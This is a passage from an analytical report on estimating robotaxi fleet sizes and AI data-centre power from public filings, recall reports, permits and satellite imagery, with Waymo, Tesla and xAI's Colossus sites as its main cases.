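In June 2026, the newest month in Platform Aeronaut's compilation, Waymo completed 1,348,926 trips in California and drove 9.02 million miles. Of those miles, 2.39 million were in period 1, 1.39 million in period 2 and 5.24 million in period 3. Figures since January 2026 are minimums, because at least one filing for each month has values blacked out.

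| Month | Trips | Miles driven | Share with a passenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 72,595 | 0.41 million | 48% |
| December 2024 | 541,378 | 3.33 million | 49% |
| June 2025 | 583,262 | 3.57 million | 57% |
| December 2025 | 1,257,187 | 8.42 million | 57% |
| May 2026 | 1,454,991 | 9.70 million | 59% |
| June 2026 | 1,348,926 | 9.02 million | 58% |

Platform Aeronaut also reports that Zoox, whose California rides were still free, completed 13,386 trips and drove about 76,000 miles that June. By these figures, Waymo's service was about a hundred times as large.

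Mileage totals include miles driven without a passenger. Only about 54% of Waymo's California miles from August 2023 to December 2025 had a passenger on board, according to Abdelhalim's *Millions of Trips, "Waymo" Empty Miles*. The share was 36% in the first month and levelled off at 55–57% from mid-2025. A new service may therefore carry few passengers for the miles it drives, so its total mileage will exaggerate its usefulness compared with an established service.

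"Miles" can refer to three quantities in these data. In September 2025 Waymo's cars drove 6.57 million miles, 3.66 million of them with a passenger. Waymo also reported 4.75 million passenger miles to the commission that month, a measure in which two people travelling four miles together count as eight passenger miles. Our World in Data's "nearly five million miles" for that month is the passenger-mile figure. Comparing it with another company's total vehicle mileage would understate Waymo's driving by more than a quarter.

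Waymo's passenger counts also jumped oddly between March and April 2026. Trips rose by 4% but passengers rose by 29%, raising the average from 1.26 people per trip to 1.56. Californians are unlikely to have changed their habits so much in a month. Waymo may have changed how it counts passengers, or redactions may have affected the two months differently. Either way, trips and vehicle miles are safer to use than passenger counts.

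Trip data reflect interruptions to service that a register of vehicles would not show. Trips fell by a third in June 2025, when Waymo suspended its Los Angeles service during civil unrest. In June 2026, trips per day fell by about 4%. Waymo had restricted freeway driving on 19 May, after seven of its cars drove into freeway construction in the Bay Area. It began to lift the restriction on 25 June, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Longer routes and the loss of some airport or cross-town rides might explain the smaller dip, though trips can also vary with the season.

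### Comparing the trip data with Waymo's announcements

Waymo told the commission in January 2026 that it had provided more than 10 million trips in California. Abdelhalim added up the company's own filings and got 13,790,147 trips by the end of December. The monthly totals suggest that Waymo passed 10 million around the end of September, so its statement was correct but about three months out of date.

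Road to Autonomy put Waymo's paid trips in California at 315,000 a week in June 2026. The filings show 1,348,926 trips over thirty days, which is also 315,000 a week, and the newsletter's average trip length of 3.9 miles matches them too. Because the figures agree so closely, the newsletter almost certainly used the same filings, so it does not independently confirm them. It may also slightly overstate the number of paid trips, since Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports* puts the share of trips with a fare at 95.5% in the last quarter of 2025.

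Waymo's national figures are harder to check. In May 2026 it was providing more than 500,000 paid trips a week across the country, according to The Next Web's *Tesla has 42 robotaxis in Texas. Waymo has 577* (2026). The California filings for that month work out at about 329,000 a week, at most two-thirds of the national figure. The rest must come from Arizona, Texas and other states, and the Texas list does not record trips.

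Mileage provides a rough test of whether the remainder is plausible. Waymo averaged 3.9 million miles a week nationally in the second quarter, about 2.2 million of them in California. That leaves 1.7 million miles for the roughly 175,000 weekly trips elsewhere, or about 10 miles per trip, compared with 6.7 in California. Longer journeys in a spread-out city such as Phoenix could explain some of the difference, as could test driving, if the national figure includes it.

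Every number in this comparison comes from Waymo. Panels of bank-card spending could provide an independent estimate, because they record what a sample of customers pays. But an analyst would have to assume an average fare to convert spending into trips, and scale up from a sample that may contain too many or too few people from the cities Waymo serves.

Redaction limits other checks. Platform Aeronaut found only 87 full vehicle identification numbers in Waymo's filings for the first quarter of 2026, when the company had more than 3,000 cars nationwide. Filings for the second quarter of 2024 showed 320 vehicles, but only the last few characters of each number were visible. If full numbers were given for every trip, an outsider could count the cars used in a given month. Waymo has at times released more than it had to. In a 2026 proceeding, it chose to disclose data on stopped cars but said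 it still considered such fleet data in its quarterly reports confidential.

### Crash reports as evidence of activity

NHTSA's Standing General Order requires certain manufacturers and operators to report crashes involving automated driving systems or Level 2 driver assistance. A single report can prove that a service exists. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* includes one from early 2026 about a driverless Waymo Jaguar that was in a crash while changing lanes on a highway. Arizona's public safety department investigated the crash. Waymo therefore had at least one driverless car on a highway at that time, regardless of what the company had announced.

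The reports include codes that link entries about the same vehicle or the same incident, so an analyst can remove duplicates and count the different cars. That count is a minimum for the size of the fleet, though usually a very low one. Robotaxi Tracker's summary of the California filings gives Waymo 7.1 collisions per 100,000 trips in the last quarter of 2025. Waymo made 3.75 million trips that quarter, so it had about 266 collisions. Even if each had involved a different car, the count would have covered less than a tenth of Waymo's national fleet.

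Crashes can also produce an estimate of activity, if we know how often the cars crash:

miles driven = number of crashes / crashes per mile

The same formula works for trips, and Waymo's California data can be used to test it. Robotaxi Tracker shows the collision rate rising by 0.9 per 100,000 trips in the last quarter of 2025, so the rate in the previous quarter was 6.2. An analyst who knew that earlier rate and the 266 new collisions, but not the number of trips, would have estimated 266 / 0.000062, or 4.29 million trips. That is 1.14 times the reference value of 3.75 million. The result is respectable, but the conditions were nearly ideal because the rate came from the same company in the same state only three months earlier.

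For a new fleet, the method is circular because calculating the fleet's crash rate requires the mileage being estimated. The Next Web counted 17 Tesla robotaxi incidents in NHTSA's records between July 2025 and April 2026, all with a safety supervisor on board. Waymo had about one collision per 93,000 miles in California in the last quarter of 2025. At that rate, Tesla's 17 incidents would imply about 1.6 million miles, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.9 to 2.5 million from chance alone. If Tesla's cars crashed twice as often as Waymo's, the estimate would fall to 0.8 million miles.

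To choose between those answers, we would need Tesla's crash rate, which we can't calculate without its mileage. Using Waymo's rate instead means assuming that the two systems are equally safe, which is what most people consulting crash reports want to find out. The two sets of collisions may not match either, since California's trip filings and the federal order may use different thresholds for what counts as a crash. NHTSA also issued a new version of its order in June 2025, so a change in the number of reports around then could come from the new rules.

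Companies can withhold parts of the reports, which makes them harder to check. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* on a November 2025 collision in Austin gives the time to the minute and the Waymo car's speed, 21 miles an hour, but the day and all the street names are blacked out. This makes it difficult to match the crash to a police report or a rider's photograph, or to use crash locations to map where a fleet operates.

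### Recall filings as a count of cars

When a carmaker or operator recalls vehicles over a safety defect, it must tell NHTSA how many are affected, even if it fixes the defect with a software update. Waymo owns all the vehicles in its filings and knows which software each one runs, so it can count them exactly. It also has a legal duty to identify every affected car, which makes a recall report more reliable than a remark to a journalist.

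NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo's first filing in the table below, covers collisions with chains and gates. The next, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), covers cars that drove past stopped school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) followed after an empty Waymo drove into floodwater, and the construction-zone filing is dated about two months later. The latest figure comes from *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

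| Filing date | Vehicles | Cars covered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May 2025 | 1,212 | Driverless-capable cars with software from before 7 November 2024 | NHTSA |
| 10 December 2025 | 3,067 | Driverless-capable cars with software released from 20 August 2025 and before 5 November 2025 | NHTSA |
| 6 May 2026 | 3,791 | Driverless-capable cars of the fifth and sixth generations, as of 20 April 2026 | NHTSA |
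| 2 July 2026 | 3,871 | Fifth-generation cars capable of driverless freeway driving | NHTSA |
| 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | Cars of the fifth and sixth generations | Rivers |

The first number, 1,212 cars, was out of date when it appeared. Waymo had finished updating the affected cars by 26 December 2024 but did not decide on a recall until May 2025. By then it had more than 1,500 vehicles on the road, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls 1,200 Self-Driving Vehicles After Minor Collisions* (2025), so the recall covered only about 80% as many cars as the current fleet. It is better evidence of the fleet's size at the end of 2024.

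A year later the match was closer. The 3,791 cars in the flooding recall were about 95% of the "nearly 4,000" that The Next Web reported at the end of May 2026. This filing covered both generations of Waymo's system and was submitted only 16 days after its cut-off date.

The summer filing counted a narrower group, leaving out sixth-generation cars and any that could not use freeways without a driver, yet its total was 80 higher. Waymo must therefore have added at least 80 driverless-capable cars after 20 April, and the whole fleet was probably larger than 3,871.

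According to Rivers, each of the November recalls appears to cover the entire driverless fleet. If so, the fleet grew by about 700 cars between April and November. But the number of Waymo cars on the Texas list grew by 744 between 28 May and 17 November, so the fleet in all other states would have shrunk slightly, from about 3,210 cars to 3,170. Waymo may have moved cars to Texas or retired older ones elsewhere. The Texas list may also include new cars that the recall did not cover because they were not yet ready to drive without a human. The two records use different dates and definitions, and a difference of a few dozen cars is too small to decide between these explanations.

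A recall can cover more cars than are in service because it counts every car with the affected system, including those that are parked, under repair or on test. In an extreme case, one of the November recalls covered 4,488 vehicles because they could drive into closed freeway lanes, at a time when Waymo had taken all its cars off freeways. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the company did so after California barred them from freeways in the state.

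In another example, Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023, after one of them had dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco the month before. Cruise had already suspended its driverless service across the country, so none of its cars were carrying passengers without a driver on the day it filed the recall. The recall was therefore a good indication of how many cars the company had equipped, but not of how many were in service.

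A recall can also undercount the fleet. It leaves out cars that joined after the cut-off date, cars running a different version of the software and, in most of Waymo's filings, cars that can't yet drive without a human on board. News stories can also repeat old figures. Claims Journal's article on the November recalls mentions a federal inquiry into "nearly 3,000" Waymo vehicles, well below the 4,488 recalled. The inquiry concerns whether the school-bus fix of late 2025 worked, so its number probably reflects the fleet of a year earlier.

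The main drawback of recalls is that companies issue them only when something goes wrong. Waymo's recalls have provided a useful series of fleet counts over 18 months, but a company that had no defects, or was slower to acknowledge them, would not leave such a record.

### Incident reports for general-purpose AI

Developers of general-purpose AI now have reporting duties too, but so far these reveal very little about how widely their models are used. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The term covers deaths or injuries caused by loss of control of a model or by stolen or altered model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It also covers harm from a catastrophic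 risk, and cases outside deliberate testing for deception where a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

The law exempts these reports from public-records requests, but the office must publish an anonymised, aggregated summary of them each year, starting in January 2027. Since August 2025, Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. The article does not require anyone to publish those reports.

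Even a full list of incidents would be a poor guide to how widely a model is used. Reports under SB 53 must include the date of the incident, a short description, the reason it qualifies and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. Neither law requires a developer to state how many users or requests the model had at the time. California's robotaxi filings are useful because Waymo reports its trips and miles along with its collisions, so a reader can tell whether a high number of collisions reflects more driving or a higher collision rate. The incidents SB 53 describes are so rare and severe that a developer with a thousand users and one with a billion could both report none for years.

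## Data-centre permits and requests for grid power

General-purpose AI leaves more public records through the data centres it runs in, because local governments and utilities document the buildings, generators, water and electricity that these centres need. Most of these records appear before the equipment is installed, so they are better evidence of what a company plans than of what it is running.

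### What each document records

A data centre rarely has a single permit for the whole site. Tennessee's environment department, for example, regulates the engines, turbines and boilers that pollute the air, not the data centre they serve. Outsiders therefore have to infer the amount of computing from the equipment that supports it.

| Document | Number it can yield | Stage of deployment |
|---|---|---|
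| Request for grid power | Megawatts wanted, and by when | Planned, not yet authorised |
| Tax agreement | Promised investment | Planned, not yet authorised |
| Building permit | Number and size of buildings | Authorised |
| Air permit | Number and rating of backup generators or gas turbines | Authorised |
| Water permit | Maximum flow or daily volume | Authorised |
| Utility's statement of supply | Megawatts available from the grid | Installed or active |

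A permit application is often more useful than the permit itself. Epoch AI has found blueprints, addresses, owners' names and the number of planned buildings in application documents. Public records vary by place. UnGovr's *Data Center Data Sources*, the source list for a public data-centre tracker, includes generator inventories in Virginia, air-district registers in California and planning registers in Ireland. Some authorities put nothing online, so a failed search doesn't prove that no permit exists.

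Permits also go out of date. Microsoft paused construction on the second phase of its Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin in January 2025, and a permit file might not have shown the delay.

### Turning the papers into megawatts

Most data centres keep diesel generators in case the main supply fails, and the generators need an air permit. The permit gives a planned backup capacity:

backup capacity = number of generators × rating of each

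A hypothetical permit for 100 generators of 3 MW each covers 300 MW of generating capacity. Companies often buy enough generators to power the whole site at peak demand, in which case 300 MW is also a fair estimate of the site's total facility power.

But Epoch AI warns that backup capacity is sometimes far below peak power, increasingly so at the largest AI data centres. One plausible reason is that a company training a model can let the chips stop during a power cut and resume later from a saved copy, so it needs generators only for equipment that must stay on, such as storage and networking. If the owner of a 300 MW site backed up a fifth of it, the permit would list 20 generators and the analyst would estimate 60 MW, which is 0.2 times the true figure. Spare generators, by contrast, raise the estimate.

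Water records occasionally contain a more direct measure. Epoch AI found a permit document for a Google data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, that gave the cooling towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons a minute. The industry's standard conversion is about 4.4 kilowatts of heat removed for every three gallons a minute, so the towers could remove about 212 MW. Epoch AI's estimate from satellite images was 210.5 MW.

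A permit for the volume of water supplied is much harder to use. Tennessee's Department of Environment and Conservation (TDEC, 2025) invited comments on a plant in Memphis that would recycle up to 13 million gallons of waste water a day. A data centre, a power station and a steel mill would share the water, but the notice gives no basis for dividing it among them.

Tax agreements usually give amounts in money, which an analyst can convert into power using a typical cost. Epoch AI assumes $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, of which $12 billion pays for land, buildings and utilities and $26 billion for computing equipment. At those rates, a promised investment of $6 billion would pay for about 500 MW if it excludes computing equipment, but only about 160 MW if it includes it. The analyst therefore has to check how the agreement defines investment before converting the total.

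### The turbines at Colossus 1

In June 2024 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company (now part of SpaceX), announced a data centre, later called Colossus 1, in a former factory in Memphis. The local grid could not supply enough power at first, so xAI brought in gas turbines.

Published accounts disagree about what xAI had permission to install. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, by the Federation of American Scientists, a research organisation, dates an offer of permits for 15 temporary turbines to 2024. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* also describes the site as "originally permitted for 15".

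The county's records contradict both. On 1 August 2024 a county attorney passed on a statement from the Shelby County Health Department, which issues air permits in Memphis, that it had no construction or operating applications for the address. The statement appears in a letter from the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC) and four community groups, Pearson, Adams, Cupples and colleagues (2024), *xAI's Turbines Likely Require Air Permits*. xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines in January 2025, and no turbine had a permit until the health department issued it on 2 July. SELC's *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI* gives both dates, and the Tri-State Defender, a Memphis newspaper, also reported that the permit was issued.

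| Date | Turbines with a permit | Turbines on site | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2024 | 0 | at least 18 | Pearson and colleagues |
| April 2025 | 0 (15 applied for) | 35 | SELC |
| 1 July 2025 | 0 (15 applied for) | at least 24 | SELC |
| 19 October 2025 | 15 | 12 | FAS |
| 13 May 2026 | at most 15 | 12 | Cleanview |

The 2024 letter shows how outsiders can count turbines correctly and still be unsure of their power. It bases its count on satellite images and identifies four large turbines by make and model, which were readable from the property line. It takes the rating of the other 14 from a news report, which relied on a stranger's post on X interpreting satellite images. Four turbines of 16 MW and 14 of 2.5 MW make 99 MW. If the small ones were 5 MW each, the total would be 134 MW.

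SELC dates the aerial photographs that showed 35 turbines to 9 April 2025. FAS dates a photograph from a flight for SELC to 31 March, so 9 April may be when SELC released the pictures. Memphis's mayor, Paul Young, responded that only 15 of the turbines were running. SELC then commissioned thermal images, which detect the heat of a running turbine, and on 24 April they showed more than 30 running. The images show how many turbines were running, but not how much power each was producing.

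An analyst who relied on xAI's application that month would have had a ratio of 15 to 35, or 0.43. The application was not false. According to the Memphis Flyer, the health department considered the temporary turbines irrelevant to it because xAI was asking to install 15 permanent ones. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* reports that county officials maintained the temporary turbines needed no permit at all. Nobody therefore had to file anything about the turbines already there.

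In June 2025 SELC gave notice of intent to sue on behalf of the NAACP, a civil-rights organisation. According to SELC's timeline, xAI then removed all the unpermitted turbines, but this took time. SELC's *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025) cites a satellite image from 1 July that shows at least 24 turbines still in place.

By October there were 12 turbines, and FAS concluded that xAI was keeping within its permit. SELC opposes the project, so it helps that FAS and Cleanview counted the later turbines separately. The Shelby County Health Department's *Public Notice* now supports their counts too. It records a request from CTC Property, the applicant at the Colossus 1 address, to convert its construction permit into an operating permit and reduce the number of turbines from 15 to 12. Companies apply for an operating permit after they build, so it is a better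 guide to installed equipment than a construction permit. Here the construction permit overstated the number of turbines by a factor of 1.25.

How much power the data centre uses depends on when the turbines run, as well as how many there are. Cleanview adds their 198 MW to 300 MW of grid power and gets about 500 MW. But the Greater Memphis Chamber, the local business association, described the permitted turbines as emergency backup. If xAI uses them only when the grid fails, the site can draw about 300 MW, and Cleanview's total is two-thirds too high. SELC notes that the permit would allow the turbines to run around the clock, so Cleanview's total is possible.

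### Southaven

Colossus 2, xAI's second Memphis data centre, gets its power from turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The earliest documents, which SELC obtained in May 2025, described a possible 40 to 90 turbines at the data centre itself (SELC, *Musk's xAI explores another massive methane gas turbine installation*, 2025). That number turned out to be about right, but anyone then watching for a permit in Memphis would have missed the turbines.

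In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that its turbines there would not need permits, because each sat on a trailer and would stay for less than 12 months (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). The first turbines arrived in August, according to the NAACP's later complaint. SELC says the first public sign that they were running came in November, when neighbours began to complain about the noise.

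Opponents' counts then trailed the real number. Earthjustice's *NAACP Sues xAI for Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plant* reports that the NAACP's lawsuit of April 2026 concerned 27 turbines with a combined capacity of at least 495 MW. A court motion in May raised the figure to 33, according to Earthjustice's *NAACP Asks Court for Emergency Action to Stop Illegal Air Pollution*. The state regulator confirmed 46, and Cleanview counted about 59 in satellite images from mid-May, with a capacity of roughly 1.3 GW.

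The gap between 46 and 59 may be real growth, since xAI was adding turbines quickly that spring, but it may also be partly a counting error. Cleanview's timeline shows 19 turbines added to the original 27 between March and May, for a total of 46, and other equipment on trailers can look like a turbine from above. The regulator's count of 46 is the safer minimum estimate.

None of these turbines was covered by the air permit that Mississippi issued in March 2026. That permit was for 41 permanent units, and by mid-May xAI had installed none of them:

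| Model | Units | Rating of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Titan 130 | 17 | 16.5 MW | 280 MW |
| Solar Titan 350 | 16 | 35 MW | 560 MW |
| ProEnergy PE6000 | 8 | 50 MW | 400 MW |
| All | 41 | – | 1,240 MW |

The permitted 1.24 GW is 0.95 times Cleanview's estimate of what stood on the site. This close match is a coincidence, because the two figures describe separate machines, although it would count as an excellent result by the usual test. Adding the figures gives more than 2.5 GW, but the site might never have that much at one time if the permanent units replace the temporary ones.

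Permits did not give an upper limit on the turbines in use at Colossus 1 and Southaven because regulators exempted turbines that companies called temporary. That exemption is now in doubt. SELC reports that the federal Environmental Protection Agency stated in January 2026 that even portable turbines need permits. Stan reports that at the end of October a federal judge refused to dismiss the NAACP's case and ruled that the Southaven turbines are not exempt as "mobile sources". If regulators enforce that view, companies will have to apply for permits before they switch such turbines on, and a count of permits will miss fewer of them.

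### Requests for grid power in Memphis

Companies that generate their own power for a data centre usually want a grid connection as well. Mathews (2025) reported in *Memphis warns it may not be able to power Elon Musk's lofty "Colossus" plans* that the city's utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water, was still working on xAI's first requests when xAI announced a large expansion. In May 2025 the utility stated that Colossus 1 was receiving 150 MW and that xAI had requested another 150 MW. Treating the total request of 300 MW as the supply at that time would have overstated it by a factor of two. The request proved to be a good forecast, since Cleanview believes from satellite images that xAI has since completed the second substation.

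For Colossus 2, the utility was studying options from 260 MW to 1.1 GW, a more than fourfold difference, although xAI had not submitted a final request. A year later, the data centre was running without grid power.

### Queues and deposits

Adding up requests across a whole grid can overstate how much data-centre capacity will be built. A developer who wants one 500 MW data centre may apply to three utilities and build where the first one answers, which adds 1,500 MW to the total. Other developers apply without a customer, hoping to sell a site that already has a place in the queue.

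ERCOT, which runs the grid for most of Texas, had more than 200 GW of requests from large electricity users by late 2025, most of it for data centres. The grid's record demand from all customers was about 85 GW.

The best long record of how many grid connection requests succeed covers power stations, not data centres. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that about 13% of the generating capacity that developers applied to connect to US grids between 2000 and 2019 was operating by the end of 2024. The rate for data centres may be higher or lower because their owners face different costs and delays. Most data-centre requests are too recent to judge.

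Requests also overstate how much power completed data centres use. ERCOT found that data centres already on its grid drew about half the power originally requested for them. If a third of requested capacity were built (a made-up figure for illustration) and those sites drew half of what was requested, actual demand would be a sixth of the total requested.

Utilities and legislators have tried to remove weaker requests by making them expensive. Senate Bill 6, a 2025 Texas law, requires new users of 75 MW or more to pay at least $100,000 for an initial study, show that they control the site, and disclose any similar request elsewhere in Texas that could lead them to drop this one. The disclosure should expose duplicates within Texas, but not in other states such as Ohio or Virginia. The fee is small compared with the cost of a data centre, so it will deter casual applicants more than well-funded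 speculators.

Ohio went further in July 2025, when its regulator approved terms under which large new data centres served by the utility AEP Ohio must pay for at least 85% of the power they sign up for, whether or not they use it, for up to 12 years. Requests to AEP Ohio then fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW. More than half of the earlier total had come from applicants who would not commit to paying for the power, so the smaller total is more informative. Some of those who withdrew may have been serious developers who could not afford a 12-year commitment, and the remaining 13 GW was still only planned.

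## Satellite and aerial images of data centres

Satellite and aerial images show what a company has built by a given date, whether or not it cooperates, while permits mostly record what it plans to build. The chips are indoors, so analysts estimate their number from the equipment outside, mainly the machines that remove heat. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the cooling equipment gives a rough measure of how much power a building can use.

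Two organisations regularly analyse satellite and aerial images of data centres. FAS notes that SemiAnalysis, a research firm, sells its model to clients. Epoch AI publishes its method and formulas.

### Finding the site

Epoch AI usually learns of a data centre from a news report, a company announcement or another database, then looks for it in satellite and aerial images. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, it searched images of the county and found a large area of newly cleared land. The buildings there matched those at an Amazon data centre it had already identified in Indiana. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre in Ohio, it also found sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

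From above, a data centre can look like a warehouse or a factory. Epoch AI looks for a combination of cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. A large building with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse, according to FAS. These signs vary by country; in China and the United Arab Emirates, for instance, substations are often inside buildings.

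The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images every few days at ten metres per pixel, which is enough to show when a company clears land or finishes a roof. Counting fans takes a resolution of about 30 centimetres, and a recent image that sharp can cost hundreds or thousands of dollars. Analysts therefore buy few of them; Epoch AI's page on Colossus 2, for example, lists five.

### From fans to chips

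The analyst first identifies the type of cooling unit, then counts the units and the fans on each. Epoch AI's model estimates a unit's capacity from its type, its number of fans, their diameter and the floor space it takes up. Epoch AI fitted the model to manufacturers' specifications for hundreds of products. Two formulas then convert cooling into power:

IT power = (capacity per cooling unit × number of units) / cooling overhead

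total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from sources other than the computing equipment, such as lighting and power supplies. Peak power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of total facility power to IT power at full capacity. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has better evidence for a particular site.

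A third formula gives the number of chips:

number of chips = IT power / (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

Server overhead covers the other parts of an AI server, such as memory and ordinary processors. IT overhead covers computing equipment outside those servers, such as the switches that connect them. Epoch AI sets IT overhead at 1.14. Together the two overheads come to 1.74 for Nvidia's GB200 system, which uses Blackwell chips.

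If an image shows 100 chillers and the model estimates each one's capacity at 1.5 MW, the site has 150 MW of cooling. With a cooling overhead of 1.25 (an invented value), the IT power is 120 MW, and with a peak PUE of 1.4 the total facility power is 168 MW. A chip rated at 1.2 kW needs about 2.1 kW with overheads included, so 120 MW of IT power can supply about 57,500 chips. At 2.5 H100s per chip, that is roughly 144,000 H100-equivalents. Any error in the chillers' capacity carries through to every later figure, so if each chiller can remove only 1.2 MW of heat, all of these results are 25% too high.

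Images don't show which chips a data centre contains. When no company has disclosed the type, Epoch AI infers it from its data on who owns which chips, assuming that chips enter use about three months after they are sold.

### How accurate the cooling model is

At Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers beside one building, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model put their combined capacity at 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower, which is within 1% of the 212 MW implied by the water permit described in the previous section. But this comparison tests only the first step of the method, estimating cooling capacity. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists 79 MW of IT power for each building, so treating all the cooling capacity as computing power would have overestimated the building's IT power by a factor of about 2.7. Google may have installed spare towers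 or may run them below their nominal rating.

Epoch AI has been able to check its cooling capacity estimates against true values in only two cases, and it describes both estimates as near-perfect. The 77–118% range given earlier comes from other cases, where the reference value was itself partly an estimate, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips.

The range also makes the model look more accurate than it is, because the largest error was higher before Epoch AI tuned the model on these cases. Another Epoch AI page, on construction speeds, reports that these estimates differed from the reference values by a factor of up to 1.5, a figure that may predate the tuning. A fair test would use sites that were not used to tune the model.

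For a new site, a better guide is Epoch AI's separate finding that 80% of its IT power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 200 MW, that means an 80% chance that the true value is between about 143 and 280 MW. The error could in principle be larger, because product specifications allow a cooling unit's real capacity to be half or double the model's figure, depending on how the operator runs it. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice.

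Epoch AI made a much larger error when it misidentified the cooling equipment at Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin. It mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative towers, which remove much more heat than dry units of similar size because evaporating water carries heat away. The resulting estimate of 1.5 GW was unrealistic for a building of that size, so Epoch AI rejected it. A mistake that merely doubled the estimate might have gone unnoticed.

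Comparing several kinds of evidence can catch some of these errors. For each building at Abilene, Epoch AI had six estimates of total facility power, ranging from 139 to 190 MW. Some came from cooling or chip numbers and others from direct reports of power capacity. Epoch AI settled on 147 MW, near the bottom of the range.

### Colossus 2

Colossus 2 is a better test because analysts published estimates months before the owner released its own figures. In *xAI's Colossus 2*, published by SemiAnalysis on 16 September, Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) counted 119 air-cooled chillers at the site as of 22 August. They estimated the cooling capacity at roughly 200 MW, enough for about 110,000 GB200 chips.

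On 17 January 2026, Musk claimed that xAI's Colossus 2 had a capacity of 1 GW and said it would be upgraded to 1.5 GW in April. Two days later, Epoch AI replied that the site lacked the cooling to run 550,000 Blackwell chips at full power, even in winter. *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* (2026), 3DTested's copy of a Tom's Hardware article, reports that Epoch AI estimated the cooling capacity at 350 MW.

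SpaceX, which owns Colossus 2, gave its own figures on 1 June in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A company files an S-1 with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. The amendment describes a first cluster with about 110,000 GB200 processors and 210 MW of "compute power", and a second with 110,000 of the newer GB300 processors and 220 MW. SpaceX expected the next phase to add at least 220,000 more GB300s and over 400 MW.

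SemiAnalysis's chip count for the first cluster therefore matched the filing, and its 200 MW was 0.95 times SpaceX's 210 MW. The two power figures measure different things, so the match is a little less close than it looks. Epoch AI distinguishes the power used by the chips, the servers that contain them, all IT equipment and the whole facility, with each category including the one before. It takes SpaceX's "compute power" to mean the servers alone. Including the other IT equipment brings the first cluster to 239 MW, so SemiAnalysis's estimate from the cooling was 0.84 times the power that the cooling had to support. That is still a good result for a count of chillers from above, but SemiAnalysis also believed that xAI had secured chips from Nvidia, so it may have known something about the order as well.

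Epoch AI's current timeline for Colossus 2 can't serve as a second test, because Epoch AI revised it using the filing. Its figures for IT power are SpaceX's figures multiplied by the IT overhead of 1.14:

| Stage | SpaceX's figure | × 1.14 | Epoch AI's IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cluster (October 2025) | 210 MW | 239 MW | 239 MW |
| First two clusters (April 2026) | 430 MW | 490 MW | 490 MW |
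| With the next phase (June 2026) | over 830 MW | 946 MW | 946 MW |

Epoch AI based the dates partly on images. Its cooling calculation for June gave about 850 MW of IT power, about 90% of the 946 MW that Epoch published.

Epoch AI's January figure of 350 MW predates the filing, so comparing the two is a fair test, though the figure is an upper limit on power use rather than an estimate of actual use. It falls between the 210 MW for the first cluster and the 430 MW for the first two combined, as one would expect if xAI was installing cooling for the second cluster before switching it on. The filing therefore supports Epoch AI's objection to Musk's claim, but it doesn't show how accurate the 350 MW figure was.

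Musk's gigawatt was more than four times the 239 MW that Epoch AI now gives for January. He may have meant all the chips on the site, including those not yet running, but SpaceX's filing doesn't support that reading either. It reports a "nameplate compute draw" of 1.0 GW on 31 March for both Memphis data centres together. This is the number of installed chips multiplied by the power each needs, and it excludes cooling and doesn't measure use. Epoch AI cites Anthropic's statement, made when it took over the capacity at Colossus 1, that the site accounts for more than 300 MW. That left at most about 700 MW at Colossus 2 ten weeks after Musk's post. The first two clusters account for only 430 MW of this, so xAI had probably installed many of the next phase's chips before they were in service.

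Epoch AI's forecasts have been less reliable than its measurements. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) predicted in November that Colossus 2 would reach 1 GW of total facility power in February 2026. In January Epoch AI moved the date to May. Its revised timeline, with a peak PUE of 1.4, puts the site at about 690 MW in April and 1.3 GW by mid-June, so the second forecast was about right. In November Epoch AI also predicted that Abilene would pass 1 GW in July, but in September Oracle said it had handed over only six of the eight buildings, or 882 MW at 147 MW each. Both November forecasts were too early, probably because delays can still arise after an image has shown how much work remains.

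### Checking a construction claim at Ajman

Images can settle a dispute about a building more easily than one about its power. FAS compared free images of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with announcements by its builder, Khazna. The company planned 20 halls of 5 MW each, or 100 MW in total.

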